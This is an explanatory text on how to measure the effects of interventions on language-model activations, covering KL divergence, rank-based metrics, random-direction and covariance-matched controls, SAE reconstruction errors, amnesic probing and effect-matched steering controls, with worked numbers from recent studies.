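An intervention can change the top token even when the divergence is tiny. Changing (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) to (0.34, 0.36, 0.30) gives a KL(p‖q) of only 0.0011 nats. Applying temperature 2 to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the earlier example gave 0.069 nats, sixty times as much, but left the order of the tokens unchanged. A user who always takes the most probable token would notice only the first change, while one who samples would be more likely to notice the second, which lowers the top token's probability from 0.70 to 0.52.

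The top-1 change rate depends on the distribution's sharpness, because it depends on the margin, the logit of the most probable token minus that of the runner-up. With only two tokens, the margin is 0.41 logits when the top token has a probability of 0.6, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Lowering the top logit by 2 changes the top token only in the first case, while lowering it by 5 changes it in all three. An intervention can have a higher top-1 change rate on web text than on a model's own chat replies simply because web text has more near ties.

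Entropy is a poor substitute for the margin (the difference in log-probability between the top two tokens), because a distribution with higher entropy can also have a larger margin. The distribution (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.74 nats and a margin of 0.02. If the top token has a probability of 0.75 and 25 others have 0.01 each, both are larger, with an entropy of 1.37 nats and a margin of 4.3, so the top token is much harder to displace.

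When a model's prediction is confident, changing its top token requires a substantial KL. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) prove this in *ProvenAI* for a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. They removed one document at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Their software didn't return token probabilities, so they couldn't measure the KL and wanted to know what a changed answer implies about it. The same argument applies to activation interventions.

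Suppose the baseline gives its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below ½. If another token overtakes it, the old top token can have a probability of at most ½ afterwards, because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. It has therefore lost at least ½ − ε. The total variation distance must be at least as large as this loss, and Pinsker's inequality then gives

KL(p‖q) ≥ 2(½ − ε)²

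For ε = 0.1, the minimum is 0.32 nats, and as ε approaches zero it approaches 0.5.

Pinsker's inequality gives away some of the strength of this argument. If we ask only whether the next token is the old top token or something else, we can calculate the exact minimum:

KL(p‖q) ≥ log 2 + ε log ε + (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)

The bound is 0.368 nats for ε = 0.1 and 0.637 nats for ε = 0.01. It also limits how often the top token can change for a given mean KL. Suppose the mean KL is 0.01 nats over positions where the top token starts with probability 0.9 or above. Each change of top token requires a KL of at least 0.368 nats, so the top token can have changed at no more than 0.01/0.368, or 2.7%, of those positions.

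The bound is weak for near ties, since it falls to zero as ε approaches ½. This matters for Faizan and Alharthi's use of it, which requires the model to be confident at the token where the two answers first differ, but answers are probably most likely to start differing where the model is least confident.

KL divergence can also be large when the top token stays the same, as Faizan and Alharthi note. Going from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.51, 0.49) gives a KL of 0.62 nats without changing the top token. KL can grow without limit in such cases. If an intervention raises the top token's probability from 0.6 to almost 1 and leaves the only other token with one in a trillion, KL is 10.4 nats. An unchanged top token is therefore not evidence that an intervention had no effect on the distribution.

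### The tail of the ranking

Spearman correlation gives a rank change the same weight wherever it occurs, and nearly all tokens in a vocabulary are extremely unlikely in any given context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, reversing the order of the top ten could change the model's output completely, but the correlation would fall short of 1 by less than one part in ten billion. Randomly shuffling every token below the top 1,000 would reduce the correlation to about 0.06, even though the output would hardly change if those 49,000 tokens shared 0.1% of the probability.

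Tail ranks are also easy to change. If 50,000 logits were spread evenly over a range of 20, there would be 2,500 tokens per unit, and adding 0.1 to one token's logit would raise it about 250 places. Near the top, the same addition would usually leave its rank unchanged. A rise of 250 places can therefore be a negligible effect or a very large one, and readers need the starting rank to tell which.

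The usual remedy is to compare only the top k tokens, but the result depends heavily on k. With 100 tokens, reversing the order of the top ten still gives a rank correlation of 0.998. *From Noise to Diversity* stored only the 100 highest logits for each problem, which excludes most of the tail. But a correlation of 0.709 over 100 tokens still corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) move of 22 places. Most of that reordering must have happened well below the top few tokens, and the correlation doesn't measure how often the first token changed.

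A truncated measure must also handle tokens that enter or leave the list. If a researcher checks only how the intervention reorders the baseline's top ten tokens, a steering vector that lifts a new token from rank 5,000 to rank 1 can still score a perfect 1. Top-k overlap would fall, but only from 1 to 0.9, the same drop as if the token had reached only rank 10. It also ignores reordering within the list.

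Weighting by rank avoids a sharp cutoff. RBO with φ = 0.9 puts 65% of its weight on the first ten depths, and the reciprocal rank concentrates even more on the top. A target that moves from rank 2 to rank 1 gains 0.5 in reciprocal rank, while one that moves from 5,000 to 11 gains only 0.09. This emphasis on the top ranks suits claims about what the model will output. For claims about whether an intervention promotes a concept at all, the move from 5,000 to 11 may be stronger evidence, and the logarithm of the rank would represent it better.

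Rank-based measures cannot detect changes in probability that preserve the order of the tokens. A change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) almost eliminates the third token and nearly ties the first two, but all the measures show no change.

The main way to account for near ties in the top-1 change rate is to group positions by their baseline margin and report the rate for each group. If nearly all the changes occur at margins below 0.1 logits, the intervention is mostly breaking near ties, whereas one that often overturns leads of 3 logits is strong. As with entropy, the groups should use the baseline value alone. Changes at wide margins are rare, so estimating their rate may take thousands of positions.

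### Target ranks in a recent set of experiments

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these measures. The researchers assign each vocabulary token a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce the token now or later. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each concept's vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

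In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They scored these swaps by the target's rank before and after. They used only targets that began outside the model's top ten outputs, so that a target that was already a likely answer could not count as a success. The swap moved the target into the top five in 88% of trials.

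They then computed a different representation of each concept from the model's activations when it was asked about that concept. They split this representation into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. With every change scaled to the same size, swapping the J-lens part put the target in the top five in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The difference therefore can't come from one swap being larger. When they also held the relevant J-lens components at their original values, the effect of swapping the remainder fell to zero.

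In other experiments, an intervention succeeded only if the new answer became the most probable. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the concept "spider" with "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, the answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This test is stricter than the top-1 change rate because general disruption could easily displace "8" but would rarely make "6" the top answer.

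A success rate that counts only first-ranked answers can miss partial effects. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for facts about them, such as a country's capital. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none. In most of the failures, the original answer still ranked first, but the intended one had often appeared further down the ranking. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101. Many of the failed swaps had apparently moved the output toward the intended answer, but not enough to rank it first.

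Gurnee and colleagues also used ranks in their ablations. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens already among the model's ten most likely outputs. The heaviest version reduced accuracy to near zero on two-step questions like the one about the spider. On ordinary text, they measured how often the ablated and original models agreed on the most probable token, and most predictions changed far less. They also ran a control with random directions. They conclude that the ablation selectively damages internal reasoning.

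The difference in margins could instead explain part of this result. Ordinary text contains many tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, such as the second half of a word, and these would stay top-ranked under a disturbance that could change a less certain answer. Comparing two-step answers with ordinary tokens of the same baseline margin would test this.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared J-lens directions with directions from two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the unspoken intermediate concept produced about twice the KL of ablating the older methods' directions. They took a larger KL as a sign that the direction matters more for the answer, but KL also counts changes in unrelated tokens, so it can't establish this. Their swap results are better evidence. In all three models, swapping along J-lens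 directions brought the intended answer to first place substantially more often than swapping along the other two methods' directions.

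## What does a random direction of equal size control for?

A steering vector can change a model's output because of its size, regardless of its direction. A long enough vector pushes the activation outside the range that later layers normally receive, and this alone may disrupt the prediction. Similarly, ablating a large part of an activation is likely to do damage whichever part is removed. To test whether size explains an effect, researchers repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same size. If the random version changes the output just as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the original direction matters.

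If the original direction changes the output distribution more than the random one does, size alone can't explain its effect. What else the result rules out depends on how the researcher defined "the same size" and drew the random direction.

### How to build the control

Suppose an intervention removes k directions from an activation h with d dimensions. The usual control removes k random ones. The researcher draws k random vectors, converts them into perpendicular unit vectors r_1 to r_k, and subtracts the part of h that lies along each:

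h ← h − Σ_i (h·r_i) r_i

This removes a share k/d of the activation's squared length on average.

For an intervention that adds a vector v, the researcher draws a vector g whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and rescales it to the length of v:

r = ‖v‖ g / ‖g‖

The vector r is equally likely to point in any direction. Some researchers also subtract the component of g along v before rescaling, but this makes little difference when d is large. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between v and a random direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

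Real activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and a steering vector computed from them tends to inherit this pattern. A covariance-matched control has the same pattern. To build one, the researcher records activations on a large sample of text, computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and draws two artificial activations from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance. The researcher then subtracts one from the other, which cancels μ, and rescales the difference to the steering vector's length. Another option is to subtract two real activations recorded on unrelated text and rescale the difference in the same way.

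Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, proposed both of these differences to correct a flaw in an earlier control. That control used the direction from the model's current activation x toward another activation x′. This direction, x′ − x, contains −x, so adding it partly erases the current activation. If x and x′ are equally long and perpendicular, −x accounts for half of the direction's squared length. In GPT-2 small, directions that contained −x changed the output more than differences between two unrelated activations did, so the earlier control was partly an ablation.

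| Control | What it matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Removing k random dimensions | The number of dimensions lost | The length removed and the output's sensitivity to it |
| Norm-matched random direction | The length of the change | How much activations normally vary along the direction |
| Covariance-matched difference | The length and, on average, the directions in which activations vary | Structure that a covariance matrix doesn't describe, such as clusters |
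| Difference between two real activations | The length and the structure of real activations | Which concepts the direction contains |

### Why isotropic directions usually have little effect

Let G stand for JᵀFJ, the product of the Jacobian and Fisher matrices in the small-change formula for KL. If the intervention adds a unit vector v scaled to length α, then

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ α² vᵀGv

G is the output-sensitivity matrix at the intervention layer. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the output changes when the activation moves along the corresponding direction.

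A random unit vector has coordinates v_1 to v_d. Each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average of v_i v_j is zero when i and j differ. The squared coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/d. Therefore

E[vᵀGv] = Σ_ij G_ij E[v_i v_j] = tr(G)/d

where tr(G), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. The average KL of a random direction is ½α² tr(G)/d, so its sensitivity is the average over all d eigenvectors, including those that hardly affect the output.

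Suppose d is 4,096 and G has ten eigenvalues of 1 and 4,086 of 0. Moving a distance α along one of the ten sensitive eigenvectors produces a KL of ½α² nats. A random direction of the same length produces 10/4,096 of that on average, or about 410 times less. Because KL grows with the square of the length, the random vector must be about 20 times longer to have the same effect. In this example, a direction whose KL is 50 times that of the random control has only about an eighth of the largest KL possible at that length.

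Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, gives a more general formula, in which Gaussian noise with covariance Σ has an expected KL of about ½ tr(GΣ). Rescaled to an average squared length of α², such noise costs

½ α² tr(GΣ)/tr(Σ)

A covariance-matched control of length α produces roughly this KL. If the variance of activations in the example is 50 times as large along the ten sensitive directions as along the others, the ratio tr(GΣ)/tr(Σ) is 0.109 instead of 0.0024. The covariance-matched vector then has to be only three times as long as a sensitive one to match its KL, which makes this control much harder to beat.

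### How concentrated sensitivity is in real models

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested the formula on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added 64 isotropic directions at 14 strengths and found that the predicted KL closely tracked the KL they observed. To measure how concentrated the sensitivity was, they used the participation ratio of the eigenvalues λ_i of G:

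N = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

N is 10 in the example above. In the four models, its median ranged from 23 to 47, or about 1% of the number of dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and rose to between 37 and 97 in later ones. If the sensitivity were spread evenly over N directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector would have to be 20 times as long as a sensitive one to have the same effect when N is 10, and 6.5 times as long when N is 97. A steering vector therefore exceeds an isotropic control more easily in early layers, so it is misleading to compare layers by how far it does so.

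Most steering vectors come nowhere near the maximum sensitivity. Shafran and Geva computed a direction for each of 50 concepts by subtracting the mean activation on neutral text from the mean on text that expresses the concept. They compared the directions by what they call capacity, the square root of vᵀGv. The concept directions had 90.4% more capacity than random ones, so a random vector would need to be about 1.9 times as long to produce the same KL. At equal length, the concept direction's KL would be about 3.6 times as large. For linear probes, which are classifiers trained to detect the concept, the advantage in capacity was 37.6%, or a factor of about 1.9 in KL. (These conversions are approximate because the capacities are medians of sums over several token positions.)

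A KL three or four times that of an isotropic control is therefore unremarkable for a steering vector. The larger effect could come from the concept or from the vector being built from real activations, and only a control with a covariance similar to that of real activations can separate these explanations.

The gap also depends on the model. Bell estimated G from the gradients of the model's loss, averaged over many contexts. The 128 most sensitive directions accounted for 56% of the total sensitivity in GPT-2 small and 99% in Mistral-7B. To match a random direction's effect, a direction of average sensitivity among the 128 would need to be 1.8 times shorter in GPT-2 small and 5.6 times shorter in Mistral-7B. The Mistral estimate exaggerates the concentration because it uses only 200 examples, which can give at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues.

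In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed G separately for each context and found stronger concentration than Bell did. In GPT-2 small, the effective rank was 2% to 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, the effective rank was below 0.2% of the dimensions, although the approximation kept only 50 directions and couldn't have given more than 1.2%. One likely reason for the difference from Bell's result is that the sensitive directions change from context to context, as Shafran and Geva found, so averaging over contexts spreads the sensitivity over more directions. The output is therefore more sensitive to a fixed steering vector on some prompts than on others, and the same is true of a fixed random control.

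### The dispute over sparse autoencoder errors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope these features are the concepts the model uses. The approximation is never exact, and its difference from the original activation is the reconstruction error.

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. He called the reconstruction errors pathological. If they were just random noise, they should change the predictions about as much as other noise of the same size. The larger change suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the model uses.

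Gurnee's random points were isotropic, which he noted might be a problem. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison in GPT-2 small and added two controls, covariance-matched differences and real-activation differences. Reconstructions again produced a much larger KL than isotropic changes of the same length, but so did both new controls, and their KL was generally close to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the reconstruction error and the covariance-matched control had nearly the same KL across SAEs with different numbers of active features.

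The agreement was less close in some layers. In an online account of the same experiments, Daniel (2024) reports that the KL of the reconstructions was higher than that of the covariance-matched control in some layers and lower in others. He leaves open whether the control, the SAEs or the layers cause this variation. The real-activation control gave a slightly larger KL than the covariance-matched one in every layer, so isotropic directions had weak effects in GPT-2 small mostly because of their covariance.

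Lee and Heimersheim's result removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their length, but it doesn't make the errors harmless. A good SAE should leave out what the model doesn't use, so its errors should do less damage than a typical difference between activations. Errors that do the same damage matter about as much to the output as ordinary variation. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, came closer to meeting this standard. Their errors produced little KL until the researchers stretched them to a length of about 50, after which the KL rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

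The choice of control also affects how well the results support the view that SAEs find directions the model uses. Every kind of SAE feature that Lee and Heimersheim tested changed the output more than isotropic directions did, but only some kinds changed it more than the covariance-matched control, and others changed it less. Features from SAEs that used fewer features at a time had larger effects, but Daniel points out that these features might lie closer to the directions along which activations vary most. These comparisons use the mean KL over about 2 million tokens, and the pattern was less clear in individual contexts.

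### Removing equal numbers of dimensions

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them, uses the grammatical information in its activations. They trained linear classifiers to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activation just before the word-prediction layer. They removed the directions the classifiers relied on, trained new classifiers on what remained, and repeated this until the classifiers did hardly better than always guessing the most common class. This method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then measured how far BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell and the KL between its predictions before and after the removal.

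The control was to remove an equal number of random directions. A property counted as used only if removing it did more damage than removing the random directions did.

The main finding was that a property can be easy to read from an activation without affecting the output. A classifier could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common class. Removing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy, from 94.00% to 94.21%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 93.75%.

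Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties: dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, and fine and coarse part-of-speech tags. They used INLP and two methods that need only one direction per class, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes the difference between the mean activation of a class and the mean of all the others. LEACE also uses the class labels and provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives both studies' results. The original accuracy was 94.12%.

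| Method | Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy after random removal | KL without the property | KL after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 2020 | Dependency | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 8.53 | 8.11 |
| INLP, 2020 | Fine tags | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 7.63 | 4.61 |
| INLP, 2020 | Coarse tags | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 3.21 | 0.36 |
| INLP, 2025 | Dependency | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 7.97 | 8.98 |
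| INLP, 2025 | Fine tags | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 6.08 | 8.90 |
| INLP, 2025 | Coarse tags | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 1.99 | 0.47 |
| Mean projection | Dependency | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Mean projection | Fine tags | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Mean projection | Coarse tags | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| LEACE | Dependency | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| LEACE | Fine tags | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 1.06 | 0.02 |
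| LEACE | Coarse tags | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded in 2020 that BERT uses dependency labels, but their control gives this conclusion little support. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which lowered accuracy by 87 points. Removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the activation's 768 dimensions. The real and random removals then gave the same accuracy, 4.67%, and the same KL, 7.77 nats, because both had deleted the entire activation.

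In the 2025 rerun with INLP, the random control did more damage than the real removal for both dependency labels and fine tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link for these two properties. The result for fine tags may have changed because INLP removed 765 directions in the rerun, up from 585 in 2020, and removing 765 random directions leaves only three dimensions. INLP's directions can overlap, so removing the same number of them may leave more of the activation intact. For dependency labels, 779 random directions almost certainly cover the whole space. Accuracy after removing them was 4.67%, the same as when nothing was left in the 2020 experiment.

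With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property did more damage than the control for all three properties, but the effects were much smaller than with INLP. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 with INLP in 2020. Most of the original drop therefore came from something other than the labels. The ranking of the properties also changed, with fine tags now mattering more than dependency labels.

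Another check in both studies supports this reading. After the removal, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels and retrained the layer that predicts words. In the rerun, accuracy for dependency labels recovered to 97% after mean projection or LEACE but only to 87% after INLP, so INLP had also removed information that the labels couldn't replace.

The newer controls match the number of dimensions removed but not necessarily the size of the change. Removing 41 random directions from a 768-dimensional activation deletes only about 5% of its squared length on average. Directions between class means may carry a much larger share, because activations vary along them. A stricter control would remove 41 directions built from differences between random pairs of real activations.

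The damage from removing a direction depends on both how sensitive the output is to it and how much of the activation lies along it. In Mistral-7B, Bell removed the 128 directions with the highest estimated sensitivity, and the KL was only 0.06 nats. Keeping only those 128 gave a KL of several nats. This may be because the activation extends only a short way along the sensitive directions, so removing them changes it little. In the GPT-2 models, where sensitivity is less concentrated, the pattern was reversed.

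### When the random direction changes the behaviour too

KL is never negative, so a random direction always raises it. A random direction can also noticeably shift a measure of behaviour, even though such a measure can go up or down. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* when they steered the kinds of events in stories written by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

One study trained linear probes to predict the type of the next event in a story from the model's activations. It then steered the model with v, the probe direction for social events, which change the relationships between characters. The first condition added a multiple of v at the end of the prompt and at every generated token, the second subtracted it, and the third instead added one fixed random vector r, which had the same length as the steering vector and was perpendicular to it. Each condition had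 100 stories at each strength, and a language model labelled the events in every story.

At a strength of 16 times the activations' standard deviation along v, adding v raised the average share of social events by 17.1 percentage points compared with no steering, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4 points. At twice that strength, the changes were +26.1 and −32.7 points. The random vector also lowered the share at both strengths. When Jung and colleagues compared v with the random vector instead of with no steering, adding v still raised the share and subtracting it still lowered it.

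The random vector's effect, however, changes the apparent size of each steering effect. Suppose it lowers the share by 7 points at the weaker strength. Compared with the random condition, adding v then raises the share by 24 points and subtracting it lowers the share by 17. The gain is now larger than the loss, whereas the loss was larger when both were compared with no steering.

Whether the random condition is the better baseline depends on why the random vector lowered the share. It may have damaged the text in general. Jung and colleagues scored stories without any events as zero, so text that breaks down lowers the average whichever direction is used. In a pilot with a Gemma model, both adding and subtracting the probe direction at high strengths lowered the share of social events, and much of the text degenerated. If v and r do equal damage, subtracting the random vector's effect isolates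 v's effect on social events. But vectors of equal length may not do equal damage, because the output may be more sensitive to one direction than to the other.

The random vector might also reduce social events more specifically. It is perpendicular to v, so it has no component along this one probe direction, but other directions can affect social events too. The KL of adding both vectors is the sum of their separate KLs only if vᵀGr is zero, which is a different condition from being perpendicular. Shafran and Geva found that, while text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that interventions added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. The pattern was similar for concept directions and random ones. In a story where a quarrel or a reconciliation is already a likely next event, a random vector could therefore change how often it happens without representing anything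 about relationships.

Subtracting r as well as adding it would help to separate these explanations. For a short vector of length α, the change in a behaviour is approximately

s(α) ≈ aα + bα²

where a depends on which way the vector points and b is the same for a vector and its opposite. Half the difference between s(α) and s(−α) is aα, and half their sum is bα². If adding and subtracting r both lower the share of social events by similar amounts, general damage is the likelier cause. If they have opposite effects, r happens to point toward or away from social events. Over many isotropic directions, a averages to zero and only the second term remains, but a single random vector, such as the one Jung and colleagues used, can have a large a by chance.

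They did test both signs of v, so this calculation is possible for the steering vector. At the weaker strength, the part that reverses with the sign is 20.7 points and the shared part is −3.6 points. At the stronger strength, the two parts are 29.4 and −3.3 points. These figures are rough because the changes are large and the share of social events can't fall below zero. Even so, most of v's effect depended on its sign, which general damage can't explain.

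## When should a control be matched on its effect or its content instead?

A random vector of equal length usually changes the output less than a steering vector does, so outperforming it may show only that the output is more sensitive to the steering vector's direction. For a stricter test of whether an intervention has a specific effect beyond disturbing the model, researchers can scale the random vector until it changes the output by the same amount as the intervention, then compare some other outcome. If the claim is about what the vector represents, they can instead build a control vector by the same procedure and from similar data, but without the concept under test.

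### Scaling the control until the outputs change equally

Ferrara used effect matching to test whether language models can report changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered the residual stream at layer 16 in eight open-weight models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. A model might answer "yes" because the alteration disturbed its output in a general way, so the control has to disturb the output by the same amount.

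To calibrate the control, a researcher runs the model on fixed text with and without the intervention and averages the JS divergence over positions. The researcher then adds a random direction at the same site, tries different strengths c, and keeps the one whose average divergence is closest to the intervention's:

c* = argmin_c | E[D(c)] − E[D_int] |

Here D(c) is the mean JS divergence over the positions of one run with the random direction, D_int is the same quantity for the intervention, and argmin picks the c that minimizes the difference between the two. Ferrara argues that matching length isn't enough, because a random direction of the same length does less damage and so makes the real intervention look more distinctive than it is.

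The match succeeded for only one of the eight models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the random direction produced a mean divergence of 0.231, against a target of 0.234. In Mistral-7B, it produced 0.080 against a target of 0.057, which is about 40% too high. Ferrara points out that this overshoot doesn't make the Mistral test safely conservative, because comparing the intervention with a more disruptive one is a different test. For the other six models, the random direction had length one and was not calibrated, although some of the paper's captions call all the controls "impact-matched".

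Even the successful match supports only a weak conclusion. In every scorable trial, with or without the intervention, Qwen answered that nothing had changed. These answers therefore can't be used to distinguish the intervention from any control, however well calibrated. Qwen's stated confidence did vary, averaging 0.620 with the intervention and 0.858 without it. Comparing that drop with the drop under the matched random direction would show whether the confidence fell because of the particular alteration or because of disturbance in general.

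The uncalibrated controls are harder to interpret. Phi-4 reported a change in 58.0% of trials with the random direction but only 29.5% with the intervention. For GLM-4, the rates were 38.0% and 6.7%. Ferrara takes this as a sign that reports respond to disturbance rather than to what was altered. Equal-length controls are supposed to disturb the output less than the intervention does, and this reading would fit naturally only if the random direction had disturbed it more. Readers can't tell whether it did without comparing the divergences. Also, a control vector of length one matches the intervention's size only if the intervention has length one too.

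Matching averages can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose an intervention produces a divergence of 0.1 on every prompt, while the random vector produces 0.2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.1, so they match perfectly under the formula, but they disturb the output by different amounts on every prompt. Matching each prompt separately would avoid this, but it would require a different vector length for each prompt.

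### What equal divergence leaves to compare

When a researcher matches a control to an intervention on KL, the experiment can show that the intervention directs its effect at a particular outcome while the control spreads the same amount of change over other tokens. It can't show that the intervention has a larger KL, because the calibration made the two equal and any remaining gap is only calibration error.

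Suppose an answer has a baseline probability of 0.20, and a steering vector and its matched random vector both produce a KL(p‖q) of 0.10 nats. An intervention with this KL can raise the answer's probability to at most about 0.41, which requires scaling all other tokens down by the same factor. The chain rule splits the KL into one term for the change in the answer's probability and another for changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens. If the steering vector raises the answer's probability to 0.38 and the random vector raises it only to 0.21, most of the steering vector's KL comes from the first term and nearly all of the random vector's comes from the second.

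The outcome therefore has to be something that KL doesn't already determine, such as the probability of the intended answer or the logit difference. The top-1 change rate is a poor choice because general disruption also changes the top token.

The researcher also has to choose which prompts to match on. Matching on the prompts that test the behaviour counts the intended change as part of the KL being matched. Matching on unrelated prompts equalises only the side effects, so the KL on the test prompts can still differ. If a steering vector acted only on the relevant prompts, its KL on unrelated prompts would be near zero, and the matched control would be very weak. The vector would then easily outperform the control, although the result would be fair, because the vector is selective.

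### The cost of a longer control

A random vector may have to be much longer than the steering vector to produce the same KL. The sensitivities that Shafran and Geva measured imply that it must be about 1.9 times as long for a typical concept direction. For a direction whose sensitivity is close to the maximum, it could have to be about 6.5 times as long in later layers and 20 times as long in early ones.

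Suppose the steering vector is 20% as long as the activation, and the random vector is perpendicular to the activation. The table gives the consequences, assuming later layers don't remove the random vector.

| Factor needed | Random vector's length, relative to the activation | New length of the activation | What normalisation leaves of the original signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.38 | 1.07 | 93% |
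| 6.5 | 1.3 | 1.64 | 61% |
| 20 | 4 | 4.12 | 24% |

At a factor of 1.9, the control is still a modest disturbance, but at a factor of 20, later layers receive mostly noise and the small-change formula for KL no longer holds. The control then reaches the required KL by overwhelming the original signal, whereas the steering vector does so by moving the activation along a direction to which the output is sensitive. A model disrupted this badly is unlikely to show the target behaviour, so the steering vector could produce more of that behaviour than the control without being especially specific to it.

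Researchers can show the problem by reporting the ratio of the calibrated length to the length of a typical activation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports this ratio for steering vectors. Vectors with a higher ratio tended to raise the model's loss on Wikipedia text more, with a rank correlation of 0.819. A covariance-matched direction needs less scaling than an isotropic one, so it would reduce the problem while keeping the match on KL.

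### Three controls for the same steering vectors

Raj compared steering vectors with an equal-length control, a label-shuffled control and an effect-matched control. The vectors came from contrastive activation addition, which averages the activation differences between answers that show a behaviour and answers that show its opposite. The study covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). Raj chose the layer and strength for each behaviour on validation questions and then kept them fixed, which gave 109 distinct settings. Raj then measured how much the probability of one of two answers changed in the intended direction on new questions.

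For every setting, Raj drew 20 vectors of each control type. The equal-length vectors were isotropic. For the label-shuffled vectors, Raj swapped each pair of answers with probability one half before averaging, then rescaled the result to the original length. For the effect-matched vectors, Raj scaled random directions until their average KL(p‖q) was within 10% of the steering vector's. This average was taken over 48 prompts, eight from each of the six other behaviours.

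The steering vectors had an average gain of 0.124, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.144. All three controls averaged close to zero:

| Control | Average gain | Settings where the steering vector exceeded the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96.3% |
| Random, equal KL on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84.4% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72.5% |

The averages near zero are weaker evidence than they look, because the effects of opposite random directions cancel. If half of the random vectors raised a behaviour by 0.3 and half lowered it by 0.3, their average gain would be zero. The effects of label-shuffled vectors cancel in the same way, because swapping the labels in every pair reverses the vector.

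The last column is more informative because it depends on how widely the controls' gains spread. By this measure, the effect-matched control was harder to beat than the equal-length one, as one would expect, since its vectors are longer. The shuffled-label control was the hardest to beat, and in Llama 3.1 8B the steering vector exceeded its 97.5th percentile in only 17 of 32 settings. Raj treats these shares as descriptive because 20 vectors are too few to estimate that percentile well.

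Matching succeeded for 94.7% of the attempted controls overall. The rate was 82.0% in Mistral 7B and above 99% in the other three models, so nearly all the failures came from Mistral. If the random directions that couldn't be matched differ from the others in their effect on behaviour, leaving them out would bias the comparison for Mistral.

All these comparisons used two-choice questions. When the models wrote open answers, a language model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4. The average sycophancy score was 2.29 without steering, fell to 1.35 when Raj subtracted the vector and rose to 2.77 when Raj added it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, which suggests that steering disrupted the models generally. A vector's specificity on two-choice questions may therefore not carry over to open answers.

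### Why shuffled labels are hard to beat

A label-shuffled vector tests whether the steering effect depends on which answers show the behaviour. It comes from the same examples, format and token positions as the real vector, so it tends to lie along the directions in which these activations vary. If it steered as well as the real vector, these shared features would explain the effect without the labels. An isotropic random vector can't rule this out, even when matched on KL.

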